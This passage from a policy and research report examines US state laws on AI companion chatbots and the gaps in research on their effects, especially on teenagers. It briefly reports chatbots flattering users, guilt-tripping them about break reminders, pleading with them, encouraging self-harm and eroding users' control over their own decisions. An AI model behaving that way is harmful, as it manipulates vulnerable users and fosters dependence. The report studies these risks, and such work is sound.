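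Most people would also not see a reminder that appears every three hours. Even the heaviest user in the ChatGPT trial would rarely, if ever, have seen one. The people who do see the reminders may include those who most need a break, but an app could comply with the letter of the law and still undermine the reminder by having Max say, "They're making me tell you this again."

Reminders could also do harm. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argued in a 2026 opinion article that reminders may distress isolated people by stressing that their confidant isn't real. The testimony of the user who felt stigmatised by ChatGPT's safety mode is consistent with this argument, although a simple notice is less intrusive. JCOTS recommends break reminders every two hours and a fixed notice that stays visible throughout a conversation, which would at least avoid a sudden announcement in the middle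 of a confession.

From 2027, teenagers in Washington should get hourly reminders that a chatbot isn't human, while those in Idaho should get them every three hours. Researchers could study the effect of this difference by comparing how long teenagers in each state talk to chatbots and how they feel, before and after the laws take effect, unless companies adopt the hourly schedule everywhere.

### Objections to these laws

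Age checks require adults to give up some privacy. EFF, a digital-rights group, warns that many people will stop using a service rather than submit to one. New York's rules on deletion and alternatives to ID reduce the loss of privacy but don't eliminate it, because a company or its contractor still has to examine some evidence of age. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, proposes that parents mark a device as a child's, which apps would then detect. Adults wouldn't have to prove their age, but children whose parents didn't mark the device would have no protection. Checks can also fail, as the Italian authority found when it tested Replika's. A company could avoid them by giving everyone the version for minors, as California permits, but adults would then get a colder companion.

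Critics also expect companies to shut teenagers out rather than redesign their products. *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, a memo from the Business Council, a New York business group, against an earlier version of the state's bill, argued that that version would effectively ban minors from useful educational and research tools. Character.AI decided to end open-ended chats for minors, so exclusion is a realistic response. Some teenagers who use chatbots for emotional support may have nobody else they are willing to tell. Supporters can reply that the law prohibits features, not access, and that the trials found only brief relief, mostly in adults. That weakens the case for companion apps, but it doesn't show that a teenager who loses one will find a person to talk to.

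Broad definitions are harder to defend in detail than in principle. EFF has warned that even a narrowed definition of an AI companion in one bill could cover customer-service systems that respond to emotion. JCOTS argues against narrow definitions, saying that policymakers can't meaningfully separate AI companions from general chatbots that people use for company, because both have the same underlying technology and similar design features. The Raine family's lawsuit, for example, concerns ChatGPT, a general chatbot. JCOTS suggests exempting chatbots that have demonstrated safeguards or structural limits, such as no memory between conversations. This seems better than exempting them by purpose, although someone would have to check the safeguards.

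Even if a law covers the right systems, its wording may be too vague to apply. In ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026), Justine Gluck, who co-wrote the Future of Privacy Forum's tracker, asks where "ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". For example, "Well done" could be encouragement or flattery. New York's attorney general can issue regulations, but JCOTS notes that attorneys general are often short of staff and that many states have no technical agency to interpret such terms.

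Ambrose also objects that a patchwork of state laws complicates compliance without reliably protecting children. Compliance costs will fall hardest on small companies, but they may be lower than the number of bills suggests, because several states modelled their laws on California's SB 243 and companies can often build to the strictest rule. Congress could replace the patchwork with a national standard, and one pending bill, the SAFE BOTs Act, would block state laws on the same matters. But no federal chatbot law had passed by August 2026, according to JCOTS, so without state laws, most of the country would currently have no specific rules.

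The American laws may also face a constitutional challenge. If a chatbot's output is speech, a ban on opinions or flattery restricts speech by its content, and users may have a right to hear that speech. At an early stage of the Garcia case, the judge declined to treat chatbot output as speech, but that decision doesn't bind other courts. Rules about age checks, reminders or easy exits might survive even if a court struck down New York's bans on what a chatbot can say.

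## What the research leaves out

Most companion-chatbot laws aim to protect children from harms that could take months to develop, but researchers have hardly studied how these chatbots affect children over such periods. They have surveyed thousands of people about dependence, but often with questionnaires that don't match their own definitions of it. Governments pay little attention to some risks that researchers know well. For example, researchers have long warned that AI could erode people's control over their own decisions, but committees advising American states have seldom mentioned this.

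### Recommendations that nobody has tested

Twelve of the 22 papers that Ferrario and colleagues reviewed state no theory of why people anthropomorphise, including four of the six with empirical results. A lawyer can describe a gap in liability without such a theory, but an experimenter who finds that giving a chatbot a first name raises trust needs some idea of why to predict whether a voice would do the same or whether lonely people would respond more strongly. Ferrario and colleagues also complain that most authors treat anthropomorphism as a finished result in the user's mind. Few examine how it develops during a conversation, which is what matters most for a companion chatbot.

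The papers contain many recommendations but few tests of them, so a legislature that adopted one might be the first to test it in practice. Several authors want chatbots to disclose that they are AI, but they don't specify how disclosure should work as a relationship develops, or what result would show that it had failed. Vian Bakir and Andrew McStay propose session limits for AI companions, well-being measures in place of engagement targets, and human review when software detects over-attachment. Others suggest "inoculation", or teaching people in advance to resist misleading human-like cues.

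The shortage of experiments is partly due to how Ferrario and colleagues chose papers. They required explicit ethical analysis, which ruled out experiments that measure the effects of human-like cues without discussing ethics. They mention Stefanie Klein's 2025 meta-analysis of such experiments, which found that the cues have a small positive effect on people's social responses to chatbots. Kirk and colleagues' trial, which varied a model's warmth, is also relevant. But experimenters and ethicists have done little to connect their work. Even if an experiment shows that a cue raises trust by a few points, someone still has to decide how much misplaced trust would justify removing the cue.

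Ethicists have also written more about harm to individuals than about effects on society, and more about risks than benefits. Having less research on benefits is a problem for regulators, who need to know what people would lose if a feature were removed.

### Few studies follow people closely over time

*A Structured Survey of Longitudinal Studies on Social AI Companions* (Pi, 2026) describes Pi and Rosco Hunter's review of 17 longitudinal studies, which follow the same people over time. None of the papers defined "longitudinal", and few researchers tracked how people changed during the study rather than only comparing them before and after.

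Zhang and colleagues surveyed Character.AI users only twice, which makes it hard to tell how any change happened. Suppose a user is lonelier in December than she was in January and also talks to her AI companion more. Monthly surveys might have shown that she became lonely in March and began talking to the companion more only in May. The researchers also changed their measure of companion use between the two surveys, which makes the answers harder to compare.

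People who drop out can also distort the results. In *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), participants who were less engaged with the study's chatbot were more likely to leave, which may have exaggerated the effects of attachment. For example, if 50 people rate their attachment at 2 out of 10 and another 50 rate it at 6, the average is 4. If 40 of the less attached people then leave, the average rises to 5.3, although nobody has become more attached. Researchers can avoid this error by comparing only the people who stayed, but then they learn only about people who like talking to chatbots.

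Longer studies have begun to appear. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026) covers 12 months and more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries. Even a study of that length can't easily establish whether AI companions replace human contact. As Li and colleagues point out, researchers would need to record people's behaviour over a long period and estimate what they would have done without the chatbot. Pi raises another open question, whether people who spend years with an agreeable companion become less able to cope with friction in other relationships.

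### Many surveys of dependence, few good measures

*Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026) reviews 37 empirical studies of problematic AI use. Interest in the subject has grown quickly. Three of the studies date from 2023 and 21 from 2025, even though the reviewers finished searching that July. Almost all the researchers used surveys, and most surveyed people only once.

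Researchers who said they were studying dependence variously defined it as compulsive use, addiction or overreliance, and some didn't define it at all. Their questionnaires often measured something different from their definitions. Dagnino and colleagues therefore ignored the labels and sorted the studies by what the questions actually asked about:

| What the questions measured | What tended to go with it |
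|---|---|
| Addiction or compulsive use | Depression, loneliness, social anxiety, low self-esteem |
| Reliance on AI for thinking | Academic stress, high expectations of AI's performance, trust in AI |
| Emotional dependence | Loneliness, anxious attachment, seeing the AI as human or warm |

A student who has ChatGPT write all her essays and a man who can't sleep until he has said good night to a chatbot might both count as "dependent" in this literature. They would need different help, and a law meant for one might do nothing for the other. More surveys with the same questionnaires would add to the confusion. Li and colleagues call for scales designed for AI companions, to be used repeatedly with the same people.

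### Which people and products are missing

Of the 37 studies of problematic use, 17 come from China, four from Peru and three from the Philippines, so this research is not limited to Westerners. But the trials and conversation studies described earlier mostly involved English speakers, and *Conversational AI and Personal Growth* found research in its area concentrated in the United States, the United Kingdom and parts of East Asia. Because researchers in different countries have tended to use different methods, we can't tell whether differences in their results come from culture or from the methods.

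Reviewers narrow the evidence further by language. Li and colleagues accepted only English sources, as did Dagnino and colleagues, while Rahsepar Meadi and colleagues accepted sources in English or Dutch. This could matter for policy because Li and colleagues cite survey evidence that people's comfort with social chatbots varies considerably between societies.

Some groups are missing from almost all of the research. Twenty of the 37 studies of problematic use involved college or university students, and Pi names older adults among the groups whose risks remain largely unexplored. Rahsepar Meadi and colleagues found that ethicists writing about AI therapists had rarely consulted people with mental disorders. Recruiting on Reddit is a common solution, but *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026) warns that it favours English speakers who are comfortable discussing these relationships in public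 and are already invested in them. People who use a companion privately, or who tried one for a week and deleted it, are much harder to find.

Researchers may also be studying the wrong products. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) draws on a survey of 467 American and British adults who talk to AI for social purposes. When asked about their companion, 74.9% named a general assistant such as ChatGPT, and only 19.7% named a companion app such as Replika. The sample wasn't random, but these figures suggest that much of the research, because it relies on Replika, may describe a minority of AI relationships. The trials of attachment also lasted no more than four weeks, whereas the companions in this survey had existed for 19 months on average, although a few very old ones probably raised that figure.

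### Why experiments on children are difficult

Young people appear in surveys, and the largest sample in the review by Dagnino and colleagues consisted of 3,843 adolescents. Experiments with young people are much rarer. *Digital Conversational Agents for the Mental Health of Treatment-Seeking Youth* found only ten qualifying studies among 8,659 records. *AI-enabled and comparator digital interventions for adolescent mental health (2020–2025)* covers 19 studies of people aged 10 to 24, but most of the controlled trials tested cognitive behavioural therapy, often guided by a therapist, and fewer studies involved chatbots. *Evidence and Future Directions for Pediatric Health Care Chatbots* found that studies of health chatbots for children often had no comparison group, and it also found a lack of safety monitoring. The last three reviews all concern health care, so they reveal little about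 teenagers who talk every night to a chatbot playing a romantic partner.

One obstacle to a trial is that researchers usually need a parent's consent as well as the child's. A teenager who confides in a chatbot to keep something from his parents is unlikely to ask for their permission, so the trial would miss some of the young people legislators worry about most.

Researchers also have a duty to protect participants. If a child tells the chatbot about abuse or suicidal thoughts, an adult may have to step in. The trial therefore tests a chatbot under supervision, which isn't how children use one at home. Participants may also confide less if they know that adults might read their messages.

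It would also be hard to justify giving a 13-year-old a clingy AI companion to find out whether it harms her. Even a mild version of such a trial would have to be very large. The hypothetical trial of a memory feature in the previous section needed about 7,750 people in each of two groups. Studying three age bands separately, because a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old may react differently, would require about 46,500 people in total.

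New laws will make some of these trials even harder. From January 2027, a company in New York won't be allowed to offer minors a character that claims human emotions, so it couldn't compare such a character with one that doesn't. Where these features remain legal, researchers could more easily justify removing one from young people who already use it than introducing it to those who don't. Removal has risks too, since some adults grieved when a company changed their AI companion, and a child might grieve at least as much.

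### Companies hold the conversations

The people best placed to study long-term use work for the companies that provide the chatbots. *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* (2025) pointed out that knowledge of how people use general assistants for companionship came from studies by OpenAI and Anthropic, mostly of text conversations. Pew has since surveyed the public about it, but a survey can't show how a chatbot replied to a lonely user. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) limits its statistical analysis to Replika users and notes that outside researchers can't readily collect data from a broader range.

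Companies can bias the evidence without falsifying anything, because they choose which questions to study and which results to publish. Li and colleagues also suspect that studies finding no effect go unreported. Outside researchers often can't repeat a study properly because they don't know which version of a model people were using, what hidden instructions it had or which safety filters were active.

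Making the records public would be a poor solution, because people wrote these messages in confidence. Li and colleagues suggest that companies publish documentation for each version of a model and announce changes in its behaviour. They also want independent auditors to have access to aggregate statistics in a form that protects privacy. For instance, a company could report how many users in each age group talk to a character for more than two hours a day, and how that number changed after an update. Outside researchers couldn't tell from these figures whether the chatbot caused harm, but they could use them to decide what to investigate.

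### Models change before the results appear

Dagnino and colleagues searched for studies in July 2025 and published their review in July 2026. By then every study in it was about a year old or more, so the review may cover chatbot versions that people no longer use.

This delay affects long studies most. *StudentBench* (2026), an experiment on AI tutors, measured what students learned immediately but not whether they remembered it months later. The paper notes that tutors may be out of date by the time a longer study is published. A companion's model may also change during the study. If Dana becomes more attached to Sam over a year, the reason could be their shared history or an update in June that made him warmer.

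Older findings about people, such as that they tend to answer when a character pleads with them, may well hold for the next model, but an update can quickly make findings about a product obsolete, such as the share of its replies that encourage self-harm. Researchers can deal with part of the problem by running a model with downloadable weights on their own computers, where no company can update it, as Kirk and colleagues did with Llama. For commercial products, Li and colleagues propose repeating the same set of safety tests after every update.

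### What state committees noticed

Research can also exist without reaching the people who write policy. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, examined reports from 18 American state committees on AI and compared the risks they mentioned with those in the AI Risk Repository. This is a database of more than 700 risks drawn from 65 documents, which its makers sorted into seven domains and 24 narrower categories. The comparison used the March 2025 version. Some of the results were as follows:

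| Risk | Research documents that mention it | State reports that mention it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Any risk from how people interact with AI | 49% | 33% |
| Relying on AI too much or using it unsafely | 32% | 27% |
| People losing agency or autonomy | 33% | 5% |
| Loss of privacy | 59% | 44% |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 40% | 44% |
| Unequal performance across groups | 17% | 50% |
| Lack of transparency | 33% | 50% |

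The committees mentioned overreliance about as often as researchers did. Each of the 18 reports counts for more than five percentage points, so one more mention would have closed the gap. But only one committee raised loss of agency, compared with about a third of the research documents. This category is the closest to the worry that a companion might gradually take over someone's decisions.

Overall, the two sets of documents emphasised different risks (chi-squared 40.04, p = 0.015). If researchers and committees had the same priorities, a difference this large would arise by chance only about 1.5% of the time. The test is somewhat rough because it treats every mention as independent, although one document may mention a dozen risks. The comparison also favours the researchers, because the repository's makers chose documents written to classify risks, while the committees were also asked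 about jobs, public services and economic growth.

The people the committees consulted may have influenced what they noticed. New Jersey's committee heard from 35 outside participants, including 19 from industry and three from civic groups. Migineishvili and colleagues found that committees generally discussed the benefits of AI in more depth than its risks. Many of the committees' recommendations were vague, and some essentially proposed forming another committee.

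These 18 reports concern AI in general, from hiring software to self-driving cars, and they date from 2020 to 2025, before most of the companion-chatbot laws. They were a poor guide to what legislators would do next, since California, Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Oregon and Washington each produced one and later passed a law on companion chatbots. However, the limits on manipulative design in such laws generally protect only minors, so adults' loss of agency still gets little more attention than it did in the reports.
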